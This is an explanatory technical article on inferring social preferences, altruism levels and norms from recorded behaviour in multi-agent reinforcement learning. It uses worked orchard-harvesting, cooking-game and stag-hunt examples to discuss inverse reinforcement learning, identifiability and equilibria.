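# Learning social preferences and norms from observed behaviour in multi-agent environments

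## Shared environments, rewards, social preferences and norms

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent receives a number, its reward, for what happens at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In most of this work, a designer writes the rule that sets the rewards. A smaller line of research records how people or other agents behave together, then infers how much weight they put on one another's results and which unwritten rules they follow. The practical question is whether an inferred objective serves a group better than one a designer writes.

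Much of the motivation comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, in which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They described four capabilities that cooperation needs, placing the learning of preferences under "understanding" and norms under "institutions". They argued for learning preferences from behaviour partly because people cannot state their preferences completely, may not be conscious of some of them, and have reason to misstate them when interests conflict. They also warned that an agent that understands others well is better able to coerce them.

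### Two harvesters in one orchard

The standard model of a shared environment is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agents' simultaneous actions. Each agent also has its own reward function, which assigns a number to what happens. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a Markov game set in an apple orchard to study how groups use up a common resource. Versions of this orchard recur throughout later research.

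*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) uses a small shared environment. Two agents, here called A and B, move around an 8-by-8 grid with 16 apples in the middle. The state consists of the agents' positions and the remaining apples. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, and apples grow back more readily when more of them remain.

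The best-known version is Commons Harvest, part of a suite of multi-agent test environments called Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives its regrowth rates. At each step, an empty spot grows a new apple with probability 0.025 if there are three or more apples within a distance of 2, 0.005 if there are two, and 0.001 if there is one. If there are none, no apple grows there.

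Suppose a patch has four spots in a square, each with an apple. At those rates, if A and B eat one apple and leave three, the empty spot refills after 40 steps on average. If they eat only when all four spots are full, they harvest about 26 apples in an episode of 1,000 steps, or 13 each. If both eat as fast as they can, they get two apples each in the first few steps and nothing for the rest of the episode.

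A harvester can gain by eating the third apple because the others share the resulting loss. Suppose three apples are standing and A eats one. Two spots are now empty and each refills with probability 0.005 per step, so the patch needs about 100 steps to get back to three. At the earlier pace, those steps would have yielded 2.5 apples. A therefore gains one apple and the group loses 2.5, but A bears only part of that loss. With two harvesters who split the crop evenly, A's share is 1.25 apples, so eating the extra apple leaves A worse off. A third harvester reduces that share to 0.83, which makes A better off eating it.

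Two harvesters can overharvest because they distrust each other. If A expects B to eat an apple anyway, regrowth will slow whatever A does, so A is better off eating it first. B can reason the same way about A, even when only one apple is left. A lone agent has no reason to eat the last apple, except near the end of an episode, when nothing has time to regrow.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if all do so. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for a Markov game to be a social dilemma. First, any one agent's cooperation raises the group's total reward. Second, each agent does better by acting selfishly against at least one combination of the others' behaviour. Third, every agent prefers all agents cooperating to none cooperating.

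Learning agents do fall into the trap, but group size matters. The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained did rather well at first, when they wandered at random. After about 900 episodes they harvested so efficiently that the stock collapsed, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. Harvests later recovered, largely because the agents learned to use a beam that knocks another player out of the game for 25 steps, which left fewer harvesters in the orchard at once. Willis and colleagues trained groups of one to seven in Commons Harvest. Groups of two to four kept up good harvests in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven stripped the orchard. The threshold is three harvesters in the four-spot patch and differs on a real map, but larger groups do worse in both. Two selfish learners may well avoid collapse, so the two-agent orchard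 is safer as an illustration than as a prediction.

The sums above count every apple equally. Most learning agents instead maximise the expected value of a discounted total,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Patience matters as much as selfishness here. With γ at 0.9, the whole future crop of the four-spot patch is worth about a quarter of an apple today, and even a lone agent would strip it.

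Commons Harvest also has variants, including one that puts apples in rooms a single agent can guard, which turns the commons into something like private property, and another in which guarding each room takes two agents. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer suite that includes the same game, traces the basic idea to work by Janssen and colleagues in 2010. Harvests from different studies are not directly comparable because the versions differ in map, number of players and what each player can see.

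### Team rewards and the cooking game

A designer can remove the dilemma by changing the rewards, usually by giving every agent in the group the same team reward. This is most often the sum of their individual rewards. Taking the extra apple then adds 1 to the reward that A and B both receive and subtracts 2.5 from it, so A does better by leaving the apple, however many harvesters there are. One problem with team rewards is that an agent may struggle to tell what its own actions contributed.

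A team reward can also measure how well agents perform a joint task. The usual test environment is Overcooked, a cooking game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from the video game of the same name. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, and then both receive 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks keep colliding. In another, neither cook can reach everything, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Because the cooks receive the same reward, they have no reason to compete, and the only difficulty is working together.

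A scoring rule with no errors can still leave out a player's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that also stocks tomatoes, and a human player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The artificial partner had trained with other agents that all played for the official score. It ignored the human's choices and added onions, making a mixed soup that matched no order and was worth nothing.

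In the orchard, a designer has a different reason to infer an objective. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues argue that a reward that balances individual and collective aims is hard to write by hand, especially when agents' interests partly conflict, and that a poorly designed one leads to selfishness or waste. If recorded behaviour shows the balance the designer wants, or at least shows that some outcomes are better than others, the designer can try to infer a reward from it.

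### From behaviour back to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. A demonstration is a record of states and the action the demonstrator chose in each.

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) describes a widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning. The analyst first picks features of behaviour, such as apples eaten and steps walked, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program starts with arbitrary weights and works out how an agent with that reward would act. It then compares the apples eaten and steps walked in this simulated behaviour with those in the demonstrations. If the simulated agent walks more than the demonstrations show, the program lowers the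 weight on walking and simulates again, repeating this until the two sets of counts agree.

This method works even if demonstrators are imperfect. It assumes that the probability of a path rises exponentially with its total reward, so a path worth one point less than another is still possible, but about 2.7 times less likely. A harvester can therefore take an occasional detour without invalidating the inference.

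Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A lone harvester who always leaves three apples may value unharvested apples for their own sake, or may just want more to eat later. With several demonstrators, the task becomes multi-agent IRL, which means inferring a reward function for each one. This is harder because each demonstrator's actions depend partly on what it expects the others to do.

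Imitation learning copies the demonstrator's actions without using a reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a program learns to predict which action the demonstrator would choose in each state, much as an image classifier learns to label pictures. Carroll and colleagues trained clones of human Overcooked players on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The clones sometimes got stuck repeating one move, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone act at random.

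An agent trained only to copy recorded behaviour has little guidance in situations the recordings do not cover. An agent with a reward function can plan afresh in an orchard with a new layout, or beside a partner it has never met. This is an advantage only if the inferred reward is right, or close enough, because the agent will also apply a wrong reward in new situations.

### A weight on the results of others

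A social preference is the weight that an agent puts on the results of others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from what each agent wants for itself, its intrinsic reward, and add a weighted share of what the other wants. For two agents, A acts to maximise

r(A) + λ · r(B)

where r(A) and r(B) are the intrinsic rewards and λ (lambda) is A's altruism level. At λ = 0, A is indifferent to B. At λ = 1, A values B's apples as much as its own, which for two agents is the same as a team reward. At λ = −1, A would give up an apple to cost B one. In larger groups λ multiplies the average of the others' rewards, so a group of n agents reaches the full team reward at λ = n − 1. The model also assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, and that each agent has the same λ towards everybody. Friends and strangers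 get equal treatment.

A weight λ large enough to protect a commons with few users can be too small to protect one with many. In the orchard with three harvesters, eating the third apple left A 0.17 better off and each of the others 0.83 worse off, so any λ above 0.2 is enough to make A leave it. With seven harvesters the threshold rises to 1.8, so A would still eat the apple at λ = 1.

Psychologists write the same weight as an angle, called social value orientation or SVO. An agent with angle θ maximises

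cos(θ) · own result + sin(θ) · other's result

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces this form to Griesinger and Livingston in 1973. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues applied it to driving in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), where a car's "result" covers such things as delay and comfort. An angle of 0 degrees means pure self-interest, 45 means equal weight and 90 means pure altruism. A competitive agent, which cares about its lead over the other, has an angle near −45. Dividing the formula by cos(θ) gives the other notation, with λ = tan(θ), so an altruism level of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 26.6 degrees. Only the angle can express pure altruism, because at 90 degrees the agent's own result drops out of the formula.

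In the laboratory, psychologists usually measure the angle by asking people to divide money. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, give each person six such choices. In one, the person keeps between 50 and 100 and a stranger gets 150 minus that amount. The researchers average the amounts the person keeps and, separately, the amounts the stranger gets. They subtract 50 from each average and take the angle whose tangent is the second result divided by the first. They class angles between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees as prosocial. With these choices, a perfect altruist scores only 61.39 degrees, so the test's angles do not exactly match those a program infers from behaviour.

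In a sample of 56 people, about 59 per cent were classed as prosocial and 35 per cent as individualistic, averaged over the new test and two older ones. The scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.915 between two sittings, but they predicted behaviour much less well. In a second group of 100 people, the test's angle score correlated at only 0.239 with cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other. People's answers about dividing money leave most of their behaviour in a dilemma unexplained, which is some reason to study the behaviour itself.

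Studies define SVO differently. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) treats the angle as a target for how rewards should split between an agent and its group, and the agent loses reward as the actual split moves away from that target. Only an even split avoids this penalty when the target is 45 degrees, whereas the weighting formula at 45 degrees rates ten apples for A and none for B as highly as five each.

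### Rules that hold whatever the goal

A norm, such as "never take a patch below three apples", is a shared rule that classes behaviour as permitted or not, regardless of the agent's own goal. Dafoe and colleagues describe norms as informal rules that guide a group's behaviour, and distinguish them from conventions. A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, helps people whose interests already agree. Norms guide behaviour where interests conflict, so they usually need to be backed by sanctions, which are visible penalties or signs of disapproval that follow a violation.

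A norm and a social preference can produce the same restraint for long periods but lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. In the last few steps of an episode, apples have no time to regrow, so an agent with λ = 1 eats any that remain because leaving them benefits no one. An agent that follows the three-apple rule still leaves apples on the tree. An entirely selfish agent may also follow the rule consistently if its neighbours punish those who break it. An observer who fitted only λ to that agent's behaviour would mistake its avoidance of punishment for concern for others.

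Observers can also learn from sanctions. If B uses the beam on A just after A takes a third apple, a newcomer can suspect a rule without having broken it. But a single incident is weak evidence of a rule. In the experiment by Perolat and colleagues, agents used the same beam to keep rivals away from scarce apples, and they were not enforcing any rule.

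## Theory: what observed behaviour can reveal about an objective

Even unlimited observation of an agent's behaviour can fail to determine its objective. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. If every outcome gives every player a reward of zero, no player has a reason to act differently, so this reward function is consistent with any behaviour. Theorists therefore study identifiability, which is whether enough observation would distinguish the true objective from the others that fit.

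Finding some reward that fits the observed behaviour is the easier task. Goktas and colleagues give efficient algorithms for it, and a game they fitted to Spanish electricity prices predicted those prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method. A reward that fits is enough for forecasting an unchanged market, but adding a new agent to the existing ones requires a reward that stays correct when circumstances change.

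### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

For a lone agent, theorists know which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart. Take any function φ (phi) that gives each state a number, its potential. Then change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and E the average over the states that might follow. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state comes off again one step later, so over a long run the additions cancel. Only −φ of the starting state remains, and no action can alter that. Every course of action gains or loses the same amount, and the agent behaves as before. Researchers call this change potential-based shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that rewards for states and actions are recoverable only up to such changes, however rich the data.

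In the orchard, let φ be the number of apples on the trees and let γ be 0.999. A harvester that receives 1 for each apple it eats behaves exactly like one that receives 0.999 for each apple that grows and 0.001 for each it eats, and loses 0.001 per step for each apple still on the trees. An analyst could therefore conclude that the harvester mainly values eating apples or that it mainly values their growth, and either conclusion would fit the observed behaviour.

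The ambiguity doesn't matter while the orchard stays the same. But the gardener's reward, written as a number for each state and action, incorporates the old regrowth rates. Leaving three apples in a patch scores well because apples used to grow back quickly when three were left. In a new orchard where apples grow back at the same rate however many are left, an agent with this reward would still leave three and would harvest less than it could.

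A new partner changes an agent's environment, because the outcome of the agent's action depends on what the partner does. A wrongly inferred reward is therefore more dangerous when there are several agents, but the analyst can also use new partners to expose the error.

### Equilibria instead of optima

An analyst studying a lone agent can assume that it roughly follows its best course of action. For several agents, analysts usually assume a Nash equilibrium instead, a set of policies such that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.) Inverse game theory is the study of which rewards would make observed play an equilibrium.

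Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the collection of all such rewards the feasible reward set. Write π for the observed policies, π₋ᵢ for those of everyone except agent i, and V for an agent's expected discounted total. A set of rewards is feasible if, for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(s; π) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

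Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt to show how loosely observed behaviour constrains rewards. In this game, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. An analyst who sees them hunt only stag learns that neither would rather switch to hare while the other hunts stag. Every other entry in the reward table could take any value. Freihaut and Ramponi list feasible rewards that make stag the best choice whatever the partner does, and others that create equilibria the real game lacks. An agent built on the wrong table might hunt stag while its partner hunts hare, and get nothing.

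This problem does not arise with a single agent, because all its optimal policies have the same value. Equilibria can differ in value, as in this example (3 versus 1), and the rewards alone do not determine which one the agents will reach. Game theorists call this equilibrium selection. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a feasible reward to support every equilibrium of the original game, but the analyst would then have to know all of them, and computing even one is intractable in general.

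Because equilibria differ in value, Freihaut and Ramponi do not judge learned policies by how much they earn. They use the Nash imitation gap:

gap(π̂) = maxᵢ max over πᵢ′ of [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂) ]

Here π̂ stands for the learned policies, and V uses the true rewards. The gap is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. It is zero exactly when the learned policies form a Nash equilibrium. If one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare, the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching, so the gap is 3. If both hunt hare, the gap is 0, although each earns a third of what they could.

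A small gap is therefore not evidence that a group does well. A team reward equal to the sum of the hunters' rewards would rank the two outcomes, 6 against 2. But the hunters could still get stuck at the worse outcome, because one who switches alone from hare to stag lowers the total from 2 to 0.

Copying the behaviour directly does not avoid these difficulties. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that in general games an agent can reproduce equilibrium play with zero error by the usual measures and still not have learned an equilibrium. Recordings of equilibrium play may not cover the states that a deviating partner could bring about. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner that only observes cannot avoid this dependence on coverage. It also gives two algorithms that can ask the expert what it would do in a chosen state. Halving the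 tolerated gap from equilibrium multiplies the number of questions proven sufficient by 16 for the algorithm that needs a routine for computing best responses, and by 256 for the one that does not.

### Players who sometimes err

Occasional mistakes make inference easier. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent chooses better actions more often but never with certainty:

πᵢ(a | s) is proportional to exp(β · Qᵢ(s, a))

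Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that agent i can expect after taking action a in state s, given how the others behave, and β (beta) measures how reliably it picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent acts at random. As β grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. At any finite β, the agent sometimes takes every action, and the relative frequencies show how much worse one action is than another. At β = 1, an action that an agent takes half as often as another is worth 0.69 less to it.

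Even so, one noisy equilibrium leaves much open. A hunter's odds of choosing stag reveal only an average,

p · x + (1 − p) · y

where p is the chance that the partner hunts stag, x is the advantage of stag over hare beside a stag hunter, and y the same advantage beside a hare hunter. In the game above x is 3 and y is −1. If the partner hunts stag half the time, the average is 1. A hunter with x = y = 1, who does not care what the partner does, would behave identically. Beside a partner who hunts stag nine times in ten, the true average rises to 2.6 while the indifferent hunter's stays at 1.

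Freihaut and Ramponi show that behaviour generally provides too little information to determine an agent's rewards. A reward table has an entry for every combination of the agents' actions, but behaviour yields numbers only for the agent's own actions. If two agents have three actions each, one agent's choices in a given state supply two independent numbers, while its reward table has nine entries. Extra structure can make the rewards recoverable. For zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards can be recovered up to a constant if each reward splits into a part for each player's action. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also derives conditions for unique recovery in zero-sum Markov games.

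Freihaut and Ramponi adopt the QRE partly because they take it to be unique, which would remove the problem of equilibrium selection. Villin and Dimitrakakis give the same reason. But in general games, the QRE is guaranteed to be unique only when there is enough noise. At β = 4 in the stag hunt above, two hunters who each choose stag about 3 per cent of the time are in a QRE, and so are two who almost always choose it. This does not undermine inference from recorded play, since both pairs satisfy the formula, but even an analyst with the right rewards could not predict which equilibrium a new pair would reach.

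### A favour or a taste

Concern for others adds an ambiguity of its own, because helping someone can look like enjoying the task. The altruism model of Villin and Dimitrakakis makes the problem precise. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on the effective reward

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

where the sum runs over the other agents k, r stands for intrinsic rewards and λᵢ is agent i's altruism level. Besides assuming that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each has the same λ towards everybody, the model assumes that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action.

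If every λ is −1, the effective rewards add up to zero and the game is purely competitive. If every λ is n − 1, all agents have the full team reward and the game is purely cooperative.

A cook, A, can pass an onion to a partner. The effort of passing lowers A's payoff by 1, and the onion raises partner B's payoff by 2. (In the full model, B gains a step later, once the onion has changed the state, but one step is enough for this example.) A may have an altruism level of 0.6 and no liking for the task, or may care nothing for B but enjoy passing onions enough to outweigh the effort by 0.2. Another partner, C, has no use for onions and gains nothing from receiving one.

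| | Passing to B, who gains 2 | Passing to C, who gains 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0.6, no taste for passing | −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2; passes 55% of the time | −1; passes 27% of the time |
| No altruism, net taste of 0.2 | 0.2; passes 55% of the time | 0.2; passes 55% of the time |

The percentages assume that β = 1 and that not passing is worth 0. A few hundred shifts with C would distinguish the two explanations, but more shifts with B would not, however many were observed, because both explanations predict the same frequency of passing beside B.

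Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version. Their Proposition 1 covers a single group in a QRE whose altruism levels the analyst already knows. Intrinsic rewards are then recoverable only up to

δrᵢ(s, aᵢ) = γ · Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ) · φ(s′) − φ(s)

where the sum runs over next states s′, and T gives their probabilities when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others follow their observed policies. This is the shaping ambiguity of the lone agent, with the partners folded into the environment.

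Watching the agent in a second group changes T. A false reward now has to pass as shaping under both sets of probabilities. Let T and T′ be the transition matrices that the agent faces in the two groups, and |S| the number of states. For each action a, write the block

[ I − γTₐ , I − γT′ₐ ]

with I the identity matrix, and stack the blocks for all actions. The rank condition is that the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Its columns stand for one potential per state in each group, 2|S| unknowns in all. A constant added in one group and subtracted in the other always cancels, so 2|S| − 1 is the highest rank possible. At that rank, nothing but a constant can pass as shaping in both groups. The condition fails if the two sets of partners behave alike, or if what they do never affects what happens after the agent acts.

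Theorem 1 then drops the assumption that the analyst knows the altruism levels. If each of n + 1 agents appears in two groups that meet the rank condition, the analyst can recover every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. If cooks A, B and C work in pairs, for example, the groups are A with B, B with C, and A with C.

The proof considers each way an analyst might compensate for a wrong altruism level, and the cooks example shows why each one fails. Suppose the analyst sets A's λ to 0 when it is really 0.6. To explain the shifts with B, the analyst must give A an extra liking for passing of 1.2, but the shifts with C require an extra liking of 0, and A's own taste for passing cannot depend on the partner. Suppose instead that the analyst halves λ to 0.3 and doubles B's gain to 4. This fails because B does not act as if an onion were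 worth 4. The remaining option is to adjust how A values the future, but the rank condition allows only constant adjustments there.

The argument also works only if some partners' rewards vary. If A worked only with cooks whose rewards never varied, λ would multiply a constant and no behaviour could reveal it.

The theorem is useful to a designer because it separates the demonstrators' intrinsic rewards from their altruism levels. The designer can then discard the altruism levels and add the intrinsic rewards together to form a team reward, even if the demonstrators were spiteful. Villin and Dimitrakakis also built algorithms on this result and tested them in simulation.

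### How different the partners must be

Earlier work has also used partners as a source of variety, with the learner itself as the partner. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) consider a human who walks through a maze towards a goal that the learner does not know, while the learner decides which doors to unlock. Each choice of doors gives the human a different maze to solve, so the learner can pick the mazes whose solutions would be most informative. The paper shows that this works efficiently when the learner's policy has a large effect on what happens next. An analyst working from recordings cannot choose the situations people face and is limited to the variety already in the data.

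That variety may be too small to be useful, even where the rank condition holds. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study firms that decide whether to enter a market where rivals may enter too. They point out that rivals who enter with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as different for rank but supply almost no information. If the differences between rivals shrink tenfold, estimating the reward takes about a hundred times as much data when it depends on each rival separately, and about ten thousand times as much when it depends on what two rivals do jointly.

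The onion example shows the same pattern. To estimate A's altruism level with a standard error of 0.1, an analyst needs about 230 of A's choices beside each partner if the partners gain 2 and 0, but about 20,000 beside each if they gain 2 and 1.8.

Liu and Lin also found the problem in real data. On 241 US airline routes where both American and Southwest appear, Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the route-quarters, so the rival's behaviour hardly varied. Even for the best-measured effect of the rival on payoffs, the margin of uncertainty was about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as much data. Large groups of agents could have the same problem, since replacing one member may barely change what the others face.

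Liu and Lin's results also bear on the assumption, which Villin and Dimitrakakis regard as harmless, that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. Liu and Lin prove that if A's reward may depend in any way on the partner's simultaneous action, no number of partners removes the shaping ambiguity. A potential can then adjust the reward for each pair of actions, and the adjusted reward explains A's behaviour equally well with every partner. The analyst must also see the agents under different transition rules, such as in a kitchen with another layout. In the smallest case, with two states and two actions each, recovering the reward takes three partner policies and two sets of transition rules.

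Villin and Dimitrakakis answer that the state can include any interaction between agents. That may not solve the problem, since Liu and Lin also show that some ambiguity can remain with any number of partners when the state includes the players' previous actions. The two-group theorem seems safest to apply to tasks like cooking or harvesting, where agents plausibly care about what they themselves eat or deliver.

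### Agents who err, misjudge or play favourites

The theorem takes β as known and equal for all agents. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show that in competitive games an analyst who does not know β cannot separate it from the overall size of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell a careful player with low stakes from a careless one with high stakes. They resolve this by fixing the size of the rewards in advance. An analyst who fixes it wrongly still recovers the correct relative weights.

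The same error in β for every agent would not change the estimated altruism levels, because λ relates one agent's rewards to another's, but the estimates would be wrong if some agents were more careless than others and the analyst assumed they were not. Suppose B's true β is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 1 for everyone. B's erratic choices make an onion look worth 1 to B when it is worth 2, so A's estimated altruism level doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. A cook who helps a careless partner would therefore seem kinder than one who gives the same help to a careful partner.

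Some departures from rationality do not look like random slips. In *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) describe a captain who can sail to a port worth 10 along a narrow path through dangerous water, or to a port worth 5 by a more forgiving route. The tired captain expects to make mistakes and chooses the lesser port. Standard IRL assumes that the captain would take the best path, so it excludes the true reward from the feasible set, and more recordings of the same kind do not correct this. Çelikok and colleagues propose a wider definition of feasibility that includes limits on attention, but the analyst then has to model those limits.

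The assumption that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards matters just as much. If A wrongly believes that C also gains 2 from an onion, A passes to each partner 55 per cent of the time. The analyst, who knows that C has no use for onions, concludes that A has a taste for passing and an altruism level of 0. Such beliefs are most likely to be wrong among strangers, and they change as people get to know each other.

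If A favours some partners over others, a model that assumes a single altruism level can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. Let A's altruism level be 0.6 towards B and 0 towards C, and let C now gain 1 from an onion. Passing is worth 0.2 to A beside B and −1 beside C. An analyst using the single-level model has two equations for two unknowns, and finds that A's altruism level is 1.2 and that passing is worth −2.2 to A before counting the partner's gain. The recordings with these two partners are consistent with this answer, but recordings with a third partner who gains nothing would contradict it. The fitted model predicts that A passes to that partner 10 per cent of the time, while the real A passes 27 per cent of the time. Observing more groups than the minimum needed to solve for the unknowns therefore tests the model as well as adding precision. This test matters for human data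 because there is experimental evidence that people's concern for a partner changes with how the partner treats them.

### Learning to cooperate without inferring an objective

An outsider may be able to cooperate with others without knowing what they want. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, ask how many recorded interactions between members of a population an outsider must see before it can cooperate with them. Two players with private payoffs repeat a simple game for T rounds, each choosing from N actions per round. The outsider aims to keep its partner's payoff close to what the partner would get in an efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

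Loftin and colleagues assume that the population's members are consistent and compatible. A consistent member seldom does much worse than if it had played the best single action throughout, whatever its partner does. Members are compatible if any two of them who meet do nearly as well as in some efficient equilibrium.

Consistency alone is not enough, even with unlimited data. Members of a consistent population may have settled into poor outcomes with one another, and an outsider who watches them sees nothing better to learn. Compatibility alone leaves the outsider open to punishment. The members might recognise each other by a handshake, an agreed sequence of k opening moves, and spend the rest of the game punishing anyone who gets it wrong. If each player has N actions, two players can produce N²ᵏ different openings of k moves, which is 59,049 for three actions and five moves. An outsider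 must have seen most of these openings to be reasonably sure of responding correctly.

Populations that meet both assumptions can use handshakes too, so an outsider with no recordings may still fail completely. The assumptions do shorten the period of imitation. The outsider copies a member's behaviour for the first T̃ rounds, long enough for the pair to reach a good pattern of play. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner about as much as before. A consistent partner will go along with this or find something better for itself. Loftin and colleagues call the second phase coercive, and Dafoe and colleagues similarly warn that an agent able to understand others can also coerce them.

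The error that comes from imperfect copying is at most

N^(2(T̃ + 1)) · |Θ| · T̃² · log K / K

where K is the number of recorded games and |Θ| the number of possible payoff types. The data requirement still grows exponentially, but with the length of the imitation phase and not with the length of the game. With two actions, the first factor is 4,096 for an imitation phase of five rounds. For an outsider that had to imitate all of a 100-round game, it would be about 6 × 10⁶⁰.

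These guarantees depend on strong conditions. The recordings must include each player's payoff type, which is much of what inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer. The partner must also stay consistent towards an outsider who has made mistakes, and a person who bears a grudge might not. Loftin and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the population, an outsider can do little more than mimic what it has seen as closely as possible, and the number of recordings it needs then grows exponentially with the length of the game.

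## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

The identification theorem assumes unlimited observation, whereas an analyst usually has a few hundred recordings and limited computing power. Researchers use simulation to find out how well inference works under those conditions. They write a reward function for each agent, produce agents that pursue those rewards, and record them acting together. The inference program receives only the recordings, and the researchers compare the rewards it infers with the ones they wrote.

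Researchers can compare the inferred reward with the true one in several ways. A linear (Pearson) correlation measures whether the inferred reward rises in proportion to the true one, and a rank (Spearman) correlation measures only whether both put outcomes in the same order. Researchers can also train new agents on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward they earn, or check how closely the learned behaviour matches the recorded behaviour. These measures often disagree, and an agent can behave almost perfectly using a badly wrong reward.

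In these simulations, the designer specifies the true reward by hand, so an inferred reward can at best equal it. The simulations can therefore measure how much a designer loses by working from behaviour alone, but they cannot show that inference beats a well-informed designer.

### Telling recordings from imitations

Much later work compares itself with MA-AIRL, a method that Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built for environments too large for tables of states. For each agent, the program trains two neural networks against each other. One is an imitator, which tries to reproduce the recorded behaviour. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the recordings:

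D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + q(a | s))

Here q is the imitator's probability of choosing action a in state s, and f is a score that the program learns. The program raises f for the recorded actions and lowers it for the imitator's actions. It then trains the imitator with f − log q as the reward and repeats both steps.

Once the imitator matches the recordings, the discriminator can do no better than D = ½, which requires f = log q, so the score f still differs between actions that the expert takes with different frequencies. If an expert takes one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, their scores are −0.22 and −1.61, and the difference of 1.39 measures how much more the first action is worth in the long run. MA-GAIL, an older adversarial method, lacks this structure, so its discriminator eventually gives the same output for every action. In a navigation task,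 Yu and colleagues found that MA-GAIL's output correlated well with the true reward early in training and much less later, while MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high.

The score mixes an action's immediate reward with its later consequences. To separate them, Yu and colleagues split it into

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and g serves as the inferred reward.

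The MA-AIRL experiments used simple simulated worlds where agents move around a plane, with 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. In the navigation task, three agents share a reward for reaching three landmarks. Agents trained with MA-AIRL to imitate the experts scored −47.5, close to the experts' −43.2 and far above the −391.3 of random agents. MA-AIRL had no information that the agents shared a reward, but the rewards it inferred for them were highly correlated. Inference can thus detect from behaviour that a group has a common objective.

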